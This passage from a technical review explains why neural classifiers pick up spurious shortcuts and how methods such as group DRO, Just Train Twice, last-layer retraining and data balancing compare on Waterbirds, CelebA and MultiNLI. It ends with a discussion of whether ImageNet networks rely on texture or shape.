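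The spurious weight then grows exponentially, because a larger output weight makes the spurious weight grow faster and vice versa. If we ignore all other weights, both grow by a factor of 1 + η(½ − λ) per step. With the numbers above, this factor is 1.02, so both weights double about every 35 steps. The weights for XOR grow too, but from a much smaller start.

Soon the third number alone determines the network's answers. The common examples have a margin of about +γ and the rare ones about −γ, where γ is the average square of the spurious weights. As γ increases, the pull of the common examples shrinks roughly like e^(−γ), so the spurious weights grow more slowly. The growth of the XOR weights slows even more, because the common examples now hardly pull on them and the opposite pushes on a neuron's first two weights cancel almost completely once the third number decides whether the neuron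 is on. LaBonte and Muthukumar call this "suppression", and it lasts for most of the training run.

By the theorem, as the input length d grows, accuracy tends to 1 on the common examples and to 0 on the rare ones. This happens after roughly as many steps as the same network would need to learn XOR if the third number were a coin toss, so the shortcut prevents the network from learning XOR from an amount of data that would otherwise be enough. The theorem doesn't cover longer training.

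The theorem also assumes that λ shrinks faster than 1/ln d as d grows. The value of 1/ln d is 0.22 for d = 100 and 0.07 for d = 1,000,000. But the condition concerns the limit of large d, so we can't use it to determine whether the 5% of exceptions in Waterbirds are few enough. The proof needs this condition only for the suppression, since the early, exponential growth of the shortcut occurs for any fixed λ below one half.

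If λ stays constant, the shortcut eventually stops growing. The rare examples are few, but each pulls hard, and the two sides balance when

(1 − λ) / (1 + e^γ) = λ / (1 + e^(−γ)), which gives γ = ln((1 − λ)/λ)

With 10% rare examples, that is a margin of ln 9, or about 2.2. If the spurious weight overshoots this point, it shrinks again and the suppression weakens. In simulations with ten neurons and a large enough λ, several neurons learned XOR around step 500, and in similar runs with 50 neurons the network eventually classified both the common and the rare examples correctly. It still kept the shortcut, with some neurons computing XOR and others responding to the third number. This is relevant to two repairs in the next section, because Just Train Twice assumes that a network learns the shortcut first and last-layer retraining assumes that it has learned the core feature somewhere.

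The evidence for constant λ is preliminary: the simulations and a formula for a single idealised neuron. By this formula, if the XOR weight starts at 0.001, cutting the share of rare examples from 10% to 1% makes the wait for XOR about 4.6 times as long, and cutting the share from 10% to 0.1% makes the wait about 31 times as long.

### When the core feature is just as simple

XOR is harder to learn than copying a number, but the difficulty of the core feature can't fully explain why models rely on shortcuts. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) showed this in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They studied tasks in which a simple weighted sum of the core features always gives the right answer, and training still produced models that relied on the background.

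In the simplest case, one number describes the animal and always equals the label, and another describes the background and equals the label with probability p. The first step of gradient descent changes the background weight by 2p − 1 times as much as the animal weight. Since p = 1 − λ, this factor is the same 1 − 2λ as in the XOR model. Later steps should remove the background weight, because the classifier with the largest possible margins does not use the background. But the gradient shrinks as the margins grow, so the correction is extremely slow.

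With the similar loss e⁻ᵐ and very small steps, one can solve this case by hand. After training time t, the weights are

animal: ½ ln[(1 + 2pt)(1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

background: ½ ln[(1 + 2pt) / (1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

For p = 95%, the weights on the animal and the background are 6.1 and 1.5 at time 1,000, and 13.0 and 1.5 at time 1,000,000. Training a thousand times longer therefore reduces the background's weight from 24% to 11% of the animal's. This classifier still recognises a cow on sand, but at time 1,000 it would fail if the background signal became more than about four times as strong as in training.

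Nagarajan and colleagues call this a statistical skew and designed an experiment to isolate it in real networks. They made two copies of a set of images and added a spurious cue that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. They duplicated the agreeing copy until it outnumbered the other ten to one. Duplicates contain no new images, so the classifier with the largest margins stays the same. Networks trained on the unbalanced set still relied more on the cue, both for handwritten digits and for small photographs of objects.

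They also describe a geometric skew, which would remain even after infinitely long training. Separating more images with a margin of at least 1 takes larger weights, probably because a larger collection includes more difficult images. Gradient descent on such data ends up at the separating rule with the smallest weights. It is often cheaper to handle the common images with the background and to use the animal only for the few exceptions. If r is the size of the weights needed to separate the rare images by the animal, divided by the size needed for all images, the final background weight w satisfies

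1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

A weight of 1 means the background alone gives the common images their full margin. w is at least 0.6 when r is 0.04 and at most 0.11 when r is 0.9.

### Simple cues, strong cues and large groups

Simplicity still matters. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) found in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that a network may ignore the core feature altogether when it is more complicated than the shortcut. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary that best separates the labels. A feature whose positive values all belong to one label needs one piece. A "slab" feature, in which the labels alternate in five or seven bands along a line, needs four or six.

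They trained networks on data with one simple feature and many slab features, each sufficient on its own to predict the label. To see which features a network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the test examples. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the slab features had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. The networks could learn the slabs if the simple feature was missing. Standard image networks behaved the same way on pictures of a handwritten 0 or 1 stacked on a photograph of a car or truck. They used only the digit, although one of them correctly classified 95.4% of the vehicles when trained on those alone.

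Shah and colleagues also made the simple feature less reliable, so that it could give at most 95% accuracy while the seven-band slabs could still give 100%. The networks continued to rely on the simple feature and got about 95% of the test examples right, so here the simplicity bias lowered average accuracy as well. These experiments used artificial data, in which it is easy to specify what a feature is. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that this earlier work lacked a general definition of a feature, and they supply one for networks with a single hidden layer.

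A cue can also be easy to use because its signal is strong. Hermann and colleagues call a cue's reliability its predictivity, and they call everything else that makes a model likely to use it its availability. In one experiment, they drew a circle and a square on each image, and the colour of each shape indicated the label. A standard image network relied too much on the larger shape even when that shape's colour was less reliable. Backgrounds and textures usually cover more pixels than the object, which may be partly why networks use them. When Hermann and colleagues shrank the background of the Waterbirds images or removed its colour, networks recognised more of the birds on mismatched backgrounds.

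They also derived a formula for how the two properties trade off in a wide network with one layer of ReLU neurons. In their approximation, the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of signal strength and average distance from zero. That distance increases with predictivity. For example, the network is more sensitive to a cue that is right 85% of the time than to one that is right 90% of the time if the less reliable cue's signal is more than 1.24 times as strong. The formula gives only the direction of the bias, because the difference first appears in a ninth derivative.

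*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) combines feature strength with the correlation from the XOR model. It proves, also for very wide networks, that training learns the shortcut faster than the core feature if the shortcut's strength times 2α − 1 exceeds the core feature's strength, where α is the fraction of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label. At 95% agreement, the shortcut only has to be more than about 1.11 times as strong as the core feature.

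These proofs use the neural tangent kernel, a tool for networks so wide that individual weights hardly change during training. The kernel measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. It can be split into patterns, called eigenfunctions, that the network learns independently, and it learns those with larger eigenvalues faster. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) shows that in linear networks, a large cluster of similar examples, such as cows on pasture, produces a pattern with a large eigenvalue, so the network learns that pattern early.

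The large cluster also keeps more influence after training if the examples within each cluster vary. For example, two clusters might hold 95% and 5% of the data, with centres at distance 1 from the origin in perpendicular directions. The final rule gives both directions a weight of 1 if there is no variation, but with a variance of 0.5, Lim and colleagues' formula gives weights of 0.66 for the large cluster and 0.09 for the small one.

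This seems to contradict Hermann and colleagues, who proved that linear networks have no bias towards available features. Their proof assumes very little variation within each class, and Lim and colleagues argue that real data vary too much for this assumption to hold. The disagreement is also partly about how to define bias. Lim and colleagues' weights come from the linear rule with the smallest average squared error, so some of the reliance on the large cluster may be justified, and Hermann and colleagues subtract justified reliance in their experiments.

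Lim and colleagues also tested a pretrained 18-layer network on Waterbirds and CelebA, and found that the kernel's top patterns matched the shortcut more closely than they matched the true label. However, they had chosen the "shortcut labels" by looking at the network's predictions, which weakens this evidence.

### Do confident answers starve the core feature or free it?

Several of these accounts describe common examples influencing training less as the network learns to classify them, but researchers disagree about the effect. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, argue that it stops learning too early. Once a network classifies most examples confidently by one feature, those examples no longer push it to learn any other. Their illustration is a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network that has learned to follow the arrows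 makes no errors, so nothing in its training pushes it to learn chess.

Formally, one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. Pezeshki and colleagues proved that this happens in very wide networks when two features of unequal strength occur together in the examples. Their remedy, spectral decoupling, penalizes large outputs so that no example gets a very large margin and every example continues to influence training.

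On CelebA, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. The researchers tuned four settings to get this result. They also tried the penalty on coloured handwritten digits, where the colour agreed with the label for 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Test accuracy rose from 23.7% to 68.4%, but this is less convincing as evidence of starvation. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so the shape of the digit could predict at most 75% of the labels, and colour was the better guide in training. The researchers also chose the settings using the test images, as was customary for this benchmark.

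The network with the penalty had still learned the colour. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the colour, it got 9.4% right, the same as the ordinary network, but it was much less confident. It therefore followed the shape when both were present. This fits the XOR simulations, in which the network also kept the shortcut after learning the signal.

*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same shrinking pull. Once the shortcut has saturated, the common examples contribute little, so the rare ones dominate the gradient and can lead a capable model to overcome its simplicity bias. Both outcomes are possible in the XOR model. At a margin of 3, if λ is 10%, the common examples together pull with a strength of 0.9 × 0.095 = 0.09 and the rare ones with 0.1 × 1.9 = 0.19. If λ is 0.1%, the figures are 0.09 and 0.002. If there are no exceptions,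 as in the chess book or the tank story, no examples correct the shortcut. Which account applies therefore depends largely on the number of exceptions and the length of training.

Lim and colleagues dispute another part of the starvation account. Puli and colleagues had blamed shortcuts mainly on training's tendency to enlarge margins, which spectral decoupling restrains. Lim and colleagues proved that a very strong spectral decoupling penalty gives a linear network the same decision boundary as squared-error training, and that boundary can still favour the large cluster. Controlling the margins can help, as it did on CelebA, but it doesn't remove every cause of shortcuts.

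### Larger networks and the cost of memorising

Unlike the XOR network, ordinary networks can also memorise the exceptions. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, studied how this depends on network size. They gave errors on rare groups extra weight, so that every group counted equally, and varied the number of parameters in the model. On CelebA, the smallest network misclassified 25.6% of the worst group, while networks large enough to fit every training image misclassified more than 60%. On Waterbirds, the worst group's error rose from 26.6% to at least 42.4%. Average error fell as the models grew. With standard training, error on the worst group was high at every size, so these results don't show that small size alone makes a network safe.

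Sagawa and colleagues explain this by the network's tendency to memorise as few examples as possible, which, like the geometric skew, follows from training favouring small weights. In the collection of 10,000 cows and camels, a network that goes by the background has to memorise 500 exceptions, which is fewer than the 600 for a network that goes by the animal and is right 94% of the time. If we discard common photographs until each of the four groups has 250, the background rule still has 500 exceptions, but the animal rule has only 60.

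Experimental results are consistent with this. When Sagawa and colleagues balanced the CelebA groups in this way, keeping 3.4% of the images, a large network's error on the worst group was only 15.1%. In their simulations, increasing model size also stopped raising worst-group error when they balanced the groups or replaced the spurious feature with noise.

*Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) found that larger models were more robust at a given task difficulty. This probably differs from Sagawa and colleagues' result because the tasks were different. In the 2023 paper, the core feature had a complicated boundary that a small model struggles to fit. In Sagawa and colleagues' simulations, the core feature was noisy but no harder to learn than the spurious one, so extra capacity mainly helped with memorising.

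The amount of data matters in a similar way. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026) treat learning as finding the shortest description of the labels, which consists of a rule plus corrections to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule for the animal takes 1,000 bits more than a rule for the background. If the background rule is wrong for 5% of photographs, correcting it takes about 0.29 bits per photograph, and the animal rule gives the shorter total description after about 3,500 photographs. If the background rule is wrong for only 1%, the switch comes after about 12,400. More data can also do harm, according to Kasetty and colleagues, by making a complicated but unreliable cue worth learning. The networks they trained on a partly artificial benchmark moved from feature to feature in the order the theory predicted.

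None of these papers covers large pretrained models. Most of the proofs concern networks with one or two layers that start from small random weights, or networks so wide that their features never change. A pretrained model starts with features for both animals and backgrounds, and either could be easier to use. Its training may include few repeated examples, which would leave less room for memorising and make it more like the XOR network in that respect. But it learns many tasks at once, so there is no single label from which to calculate λ, and a combination rare in one task may be common in another.

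## Repairing the bird classifier, with and without labels for the groups

Standard training lowers the average loss, and the 56 waterbirds on land hardly affect an average over 4,795 images. Sagawa and colleagues used Waterbirds to test group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which instead trains the network to lower the loss on whichever group has the highest average loss.

### A weight for each group

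Let L₁ to L₄ be the average training losses in the four groups. Standard training minimises their average, weighted by group size. Group DRO looks for the network with the smallest value of

max(L₁, L₂, L₃, L₄)

This maximum is awkward to minimise directly, because the worst group can change from one step to the next. Sagawa and colleagues therefore give each group a weight q, with all weights adding up to 1. The maximum equals the largest possible value of q₁L₁ + q₂L₂ + q₃L₃ + q₄L₄, since that sum is largest when all the weight is on the worst group. The training program then adjusts the weights and the network in turn:

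1. Pick a group at random, with equal chances, and draw a training example from it.
2. Compute the network's loss on the example, and multiply the group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a small step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Change the network to reduce the loss on this example, scaling the usual step by the group's new weight.

Suppose all four weights are 0.25, η is 0.1, and the program draws a waterbird on land. The network gives "waterbird" a probability of 14%, which is a loss of about 2. The group's weight becomes 0.25 × e^0.2 = 0.305, and the weights now add up to 1.055. Dividing by this sum gives waterbirds on land a weight of 0.289 and the other groups 0.237 each. The network therefore takes 0.289 times the usual step for this image. A landbird in a forest with a loss of 0.05 would have raised its group's weight by only half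 a percent.

These small changes add up. If the loss stayed at 2 for waterbirds on land and at 0.05 for each of the other groups, waterbirds on land would hold 94% of the weight after 20 draws from each group. In practice, their loss falls as the network learns, and their share of the weight shrinks once other groups have higher losses.

An earlier algorithm picked the group with the worst average loss at each step, which was sometimes unstable. The gradual version adds less than 5% to the training time. Sagawa and colleagues proved that its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps if the loss is convex, which means it has no separate valleys where training can get stuck. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, because their losses aren't convex.

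### Why group DRO needs regularisation

The new objective was not enough by itself. These are the worst-group accuracies on the test sets:

| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, usual settings | 60.0% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO, usual settings | 76.9% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty on large weights | 84.6% | 86.7% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty and adjustment for group size | 90.5% | 87.8% |

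With the usual settings, both kinds of training continue until the network classifies almost every training image correctly. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so the network is nearly perfect by either objective, even if it has only memorised the waterbirds on land. A loss of 0.001 would multiply a group's weight by only 1.0001. The gain on Waterbirds presumably comes from earlier in training, when the losses still differed between groups.

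Regularisation restricts a network so that it can't fit the training data as closely. Sagawa and colleagues made the penalty on large weights 10,000 times as strong as usual for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA. The network then had to make some errors in training, and the objective determined which groups they fell in. Standard training did poorly on the rare group, as described earlier, while group DRO classified 97.5% of its worst training group correctly. Stopping after one pass through the data worked about as well as the penalty, with 86.0% accuracy on the worst test group of Waterbirds and 88.3% on that of CelebA.

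Even with the penalty, accuracy in the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point in the largest group. To allow for this larger drop in small groups, the adjustment for group size adds C/√n to the loss of a group with n training examples. With C = 2, the best value for Waterbirds, the program adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of the 3,498 landbirds on land. It therefore keeps reducing the small group's training loss even after that loss has fallen below those of the other groups. With C = 4, the adjustment was too large and the model did worse on the large groups.

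### Fixed weights and the sentence task

Upweighting is a simpler repair that samples every group equally often and keeps the group weights fixed during training. After a wider search for good settings, Sagawa and colleagues reached 88.0% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds with upweighting, compared with 91.4% for group DRO. On CelebA, upweighting reached 83.3% and group DRO 88.9%.

The difference was much larger on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious attribute is the presence of a negation word such as "never". Upweighting scored 64.8%, standard training 66.4% and group DRO 77.7%.

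Upweighting gives examples from small groups more influence, whether or not those groups are difficult. In MultiNLI, the smallest group has 1,521 pairs in which the second sentence contains a negation word but follows from the first. The largest group has 67,376 pairs, so upweighting gives each pair in the smallest group about 44 times as much influence as a pair in the largest. But the smallest group isn't the hardest. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) found that a model with standard training classified 80.4% of it correctly, compared with 77.0% of the contradictions without a negation word, a group of more than 57,000 pairs. Group DRO bases its weights on each group's loss, so it can give more weight to a large group if that group is difficult.

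Fixed weights that lead to the group DRO solution always exist if the loss is convex, but they may not exist for neural networks. Suppose there are two groups and training can produce only three models. The first has a loss of 0.6 in both groups, the second has a loss of 0 in one group and 1 in the other, and the third has the reverse. Group DRO picks the first model. Under any fixed weights, the first model's weighted average loss is 0.6 and at least one of the others has 0.5 or less, so minimizing that average never picks the first. Sagawa and colleagues prove the point with a similar example.

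The evidence that upweighting does worse than standard training is weaker. The 1.6-point gap is no larger than the sampling error of either score, and *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) found the opposite order, with 69.6% for upweighting and 67.6% for standard training. It did confirm group DRO's large lead, with a score of 78.0%.

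### Training twice and upweighting the errors

Group DRO requires someone to record the background of every training image. Liu and colleagues avoid this with a method called Just Train Twice. They train a network in the standard way but stop early, list the training images it gets wrong, and then train a second network on the same images, with the listed ones repeated many times. If the first network has learned mainly the background, most of its mistakes should be birds on the wrong background.

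On Waterbirds, the list contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19% of it. The published rates imply that more than half of the list was waterbirds on water, their usual background. The first network probably missed them because waterbirds are the less common label. Without these images, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. It was still 86% when each listed image was replaced with a random one from the same group, so the method works by changing the mix of groups and does not depend on finding particular images.

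Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, provide some support for using mistakes in this way. They ranked training examples by how far a trained network's answer was from the label, and the ranking picked out the rare combinations much better than chance in all five datasets they compared. But when they trained networks on small subsets chosen for difficulty, the subsets with a weaker spurious correlation did not reliably produce more robust networks.

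Just Train Twice still needs group labels to choose its settings. On Waterbirds, the first network has to train for 40 to 60 passes, because stopping earlier or later makes the list less informative. Liu and colleagues chose this number and the other settings by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, whose backgrounds are known. When they chose by average accuracy instead, the worst-group score fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. But a few labels were enough on Waterbirds, where the score was 86.9% with 119 validation images and fell to 76.0% only when they halved that number.

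Choosing settings this carefully also helps standard training. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and kept the one with the best worst-group validation accuracy. Standard training then reached 85.5% on Waterbirds, and Just Train Twice reached 85.6%. On CelebA, standard training reached 79.7% and Just Train Twice 75.6%, although the scores for Just Train Twice varied widely between runs. Much of the apparent advantage of Just Train Twice may therefore come from the validation labels.

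### Retraining only the last layer

In an image network, all layers but the last turn the picture into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer adds these up with different weights to choose a label. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, suspected that the problem lay only in the last layer. They trained a network in the standard way, then replaced its last layer with one fitted on a small set containing the same number of images from each group. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%.

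To see what the standard network had learned, they trained networks with different shares of matching backgrounds and tested them on ordinary Waterbirds images and on birds against plain grey. The table gives the accuracy on the worst group:

| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% matching backgrounds | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% matching | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% matching | 38.4% | 94% |
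| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network trained only on birds against their usual backgrounds recognised birds on grey almost as well as a network trained only on birds on grey. The first network had learned useful features for the bird but gave too much weight to background features. They also found that its score for a picture was approximately the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, which helps explain why reweighting the features is enough to repair the classifier.

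The last row of the table is a reason for some caution. The network trained on grey images could not have learned to associate birds with lakes, but it scored only 75.2% on images with the backgrounds restored. Apparently, an unfamiliar, busy background itself makes classification harder, and a network has to learn to ignore it.

The networks in the table had also learned features for birds during pretraining, so Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the test without pretraining, on the stacked pictures that Shah and colleagues had used to demonstrate simplicity bias. When the digit agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of the training pictures, a new last layer recognised the cars and trucks almost as well as a network trained on the vehicles alone. When the digit agreed in every picture, the network's features lacked much of the information about the vehicles. As in the XOR simulations, a few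 exceptions were enough for the network to learn the core feature alongside the shortcut.

The new last layer needs images that the network has not trained on, because the network already fits its training images, including the exceptions it has memorised. Jo and colleagues list a score of 80.7% on CelebA for a version that reuses the training images, while Kirichenko and colleagues got 88.3% with validation images. The Waterbirds validation set also has balanced backgrounds, so it should contain roughly 140 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the training set. Part of the method's lead over group DRO may come from these extra examples.

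### Throwing most of the data away

Idrissi and colleagues also tested the balancing described earlier, randomly discarding images until every group was as small as the smallest. For Waterbirds, that leaves 4 × 56 = 224 images, less than 5% of the training set. In their experiments, standard training on such a subset reached 89.1% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 87.1% for group DRO on all the images. Each pass through the data was also about seven times as fast with the subset.

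Discarding images depends much less on regularisation than upweighting does. Without early stopping or a strong penalty, worst-group accuracy over four datasets fell by an average of 1.5 points with discarding, 12 with upweighting and 10 with group DRO. A possible explanation comes from the theory of linear models, in which long training leads to the boundary with the largest margin. That boundary depends only on the examples nearest to it, so removing some of them moves it, while giving them more weight doesn't change where it ends up.

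Discarding training pairs did poorly on MultiNLI, at 68.9%. Only 7% of the pairs have the negation word in the second sentence that creates the shortcut, but removing the shortcut this way discards 96% of the pairs. On Waterbirds, 224 images were probably enough because the pretrained network needed to learn so little.

### Which labels each method uses

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (Ghosal and Li, 2023) makes better use of a small number of group labels. It trains a classifier on the labelled validation images to predict the background of each training image, then runs group DRO with the predicted probabilities instead of fixed groups. If a background is 70% likely to be water, 70% of the image's loss counts towards the water group for that bird type and 30% towards the land group. This suits Waterbirds, where some backgrounds show both land and water.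 With labels on only 5% of the validation set, or about 60 images, the method still scored 89.2%.

Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, learn a separate weight for each image. They hold out a tenth of the training images from the first training run, then retrain the last layer on that tenth. Before each round of retraining, they estimate how slightly increasing each image's weight would change the model's loss on labelled images from the four groups, and they raise the weights where this would help the worst groups. The best weights did not add up to the same total for each group. The method lost little accuracy when the researchers mislabelled the class of up to 40% of the held-out images.

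Their comparison includes SELF, which uses no group labels. It finds images on which two versions of a network disagree and retrains the last layer on them. LaBonte and Muthukumar, who analysed the XOR network, developed SELF with Abhishek Kumar.

In the table below, the first three rows of scores come from Sagawa and colleagues, the next two from Idrissi and colleagues, and the last from Qiao and colleagues. The others come from the papers that introduced the methods.

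| Method | Procedure | Waterbirds | CelebA | Group labels for training | Group labels for choosing settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Minimise the average loss | 63.7% | 47.8% | None | Validation set |
| Upweighting | Draw every group equally often | 88.0% | 83.3% | Training set | Validation set |
| Group DRO | Raise the weight of groups with high loss | 91.4% | 88.9% | Training set | Validation set |
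| Discarding | Cut every group to the size of the smallest | 89.1% | 85.6% | Training set | Validation set |
| Class balancing | Draw every class equally often | 86.1% | 82.9% | None | Validation set |
| Just Train Twice | Train, find the errors, upweight them, train again | 86.7% | 81.1% | None | Validation set |
| Last-layer retraining | Refit the last layer on balanced groups | 92.9% | 88.3% | Validation set | Validation set |
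| Probabilistic groups | Predict each image's group, then use group DRO | 91.0% | 90.0% | Validation set | Validation set |
| Weights for each image | Learn weights that help the worst group, refit the last layer | 92.9% | 87.0% | Half of the validation set | Other half |
| SELF | Refit the last layer where two networks disagree | 93.0% | 83.9% | None | None |

As with the earlier scores, differences of a few points between teams mean little. Class balancing does surprisingly well for a method that ignores the background during training, partly because the rarest group in each dataset belongs to the rarer class.

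### When the groups change or the labels are wrong

All these methods rely on the rare examples used for training or tuning being similar to those the model is later used on. Jo and colleagues tested this on CelebA by restricting the blond men in the training set to those without glasses and the blond men in the test set to those with glasses. Glasses have nothing to do with hair colour, but the worst-group accuracy of group DRO fell from 89.3% to 59.8%, and that of last-layer retraining on the training images fell from 80.7% to 50.3%. This did far more damage than the change of waterbird species described earlier.

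Their own method also fell, from 90.4% to 72.1%, but remained ahead. It modifies group DRO by shifting each image's features slightly in the direction that increases the loss and training on the shifted features. The maximum distance is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the size of the group, so the smallest groups get the largest shifts. This prepares the network for examples somewhat unlike its training examples, without anyone having to predict that the difference will be glasses.

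Group DRO is less sensitive to badly chosen groups. Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in CelebA with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones, such as smiling and having an oval face. Combined with hair colour, these yes-or-no attributes define 64 groups. Group DRO scored 78.9% on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% when it used gender and 37.8% for standard training. A good proxy may therefore be enough, but somebody still has to suspect something close to the real shortcut to choose one.

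This test had one shortcut and four distractions. Several real shortcuts at once are harder to handle because few images contradict all of them. Suppose Waterbirds had a second cue, such as a boat or a tree, that also matched the bird 95% of the time, independently of the background. Only 0.25% of the images would contradict both cues, including about three waterbirds in the whole training set. Balancing the backgrounds alone would leave the second cue as reliable as before. Some benchmarks include such combinations. For example, Dharmasiri and colleagues used versions of UrbanCars, a collection of car pictures in which the background, an accompanying object or both correlate with the label.

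### The cost in average accuracy and false alarms

Group DRO lowered average accuracy from 97.0% to 93.5% on Waterbirds, from 94.9% to 92.9% on CelebA and from 82.8% to 81.4% on MultiNLI. On 10,000 bird images with the same mix of groups as the training data, it would make 650 errors instead of 300. Among the roughly 117 images of waterbirds on land, assuming they are the worst group, errors would fall from about 42 to 10. A developer who expects the same mix in use and considers all errors equally bad is better off keeping the standard network.

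The drop in average accuracy varies, however. In the results mentioned earlier, Jo and colleagues list the version of last-layer retraining that reuses the training images at only 0.3 points below standard training. But Just Train Twice lowered the average on CelebA from 95.6% to 88.0%.

Worst-group accuracy also does not measure false alarms. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, a network with standard training recognised 47.2% of the blond men in CelebA and wrongly called 0.7% of the other men blond. At those rates, in the training set of 1,387 blond men and 66,874 other men, about 58% of the men it called blond would be blond. If a repaired network recognised 89% of the blond men but wrongly called 7% of the others blond, its worst-group accuracy would be much better, but only 21% of the men it called blond would be blond.

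In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found this trade-off among the models they trained. Those with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision (the share of positive answers that are correct) in the class where precision was worst. In a hospital, this could mean sending many healthy patients for further tests.

### Comparing twenty methods on twelve datasets

Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models to compare 20 methods on 12 collections of images, X-rays and text, trying 16 combinations of settings for each method. In their hardest test, no group labels were available, even for choosing settings, so methods that normally use groups had to use the classes instead.

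| Worst-group accuracy without group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | Average of 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.1% | 57.6% | 59.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 71.2% | 48.3% | 60.1% |
| Group DRO | 73.1% | 68.3% | 64.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | 89.0% | 73.7% | 66.2% |

Last-layer retraining had the best average, although its 89.0% on Waterbirds may be partly due to the balanced backgrounds of the validation set. A separate experiment by Yang and colleagues also supports the idea behind it. They balanced the data either while the network learned its features or only while it learned its last layer. On datasets with strong spurious correlations, balancing for the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points, while balancing for the features lowered it by 0.3.

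The methods helped with spurious correlations and rare classes, but hardly at all when an attribute value was uncommon across all labels. When the test images had attributes absent from training, such as new backgrounds, the methods did no better than standard training and sometimes worse. A repaired cow classifier might therefore handle cows on sand but still fail on cows in snow if its training images had no snow.

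Their most useful result for practice is about how to choose settings. On six datasets, choosing by average accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below that of the best possible choice. Choosing by accuracy on the worst class, which requires only the ordinary labels, reduced the gap to 1.8 points.

This would not have helped with the cows and camels in the first section. The exceptions there are spread evenly over the two classes, so worst-class accuracy would favour the background rule, as average accuracy does. Only labels for the backgrounds would reveal the problem.

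Worst-group accuracy also rose consistently when Yang and colleagues started with networks pretrained on larger and more varied collections of photographs.

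## Texture or shape: what photograph classifiers rely on

Most of the networks that researchers repaired on Waterbirds had first learned to classify ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. An object's shape and surface nearly always go together in these photographs, since almost everything shaped like a cat has cat fur. A network could recognise cats by either one, and researchers could not tell which from its accuracy on ordinary test photographs. They have tried to find out by combining one object's shape with another's surface, and by removing either shape or surface, but the results seem to conflict.

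### A cat with the skin of an elephant

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. They collected 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle. They also collected 48 pictures of textures, three per category. For an animal, the texture was a patch of its skin or fur, and for a bottle, it was many bottles together. They kept only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly.

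They then used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. They made five images for each of the 16 × 16 pairings of shape and texture, 1,280 in total. When analyzing the results, they left out the 80 images in which shape and texture came from the same category.

In their best-known example, a ResNet-50 gave a photograph of a cat a 71% probability of being a tabby. When the same cat was shown with the texture of elephant skin, the network gave "Indian elephant" a 64% probability, and its top three answers included no kind of cat.

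Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions did not mention shape or texture. The table counts only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture:

| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

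To test whether a network could learn to use shape instead, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these restyled photographs chose shape over texture 81% of the time. It also did well on ordinary photographs, with the right category among its top five guesses 82.6% of the time. By the same measure, a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs scored only 16.4% on restyled ones.

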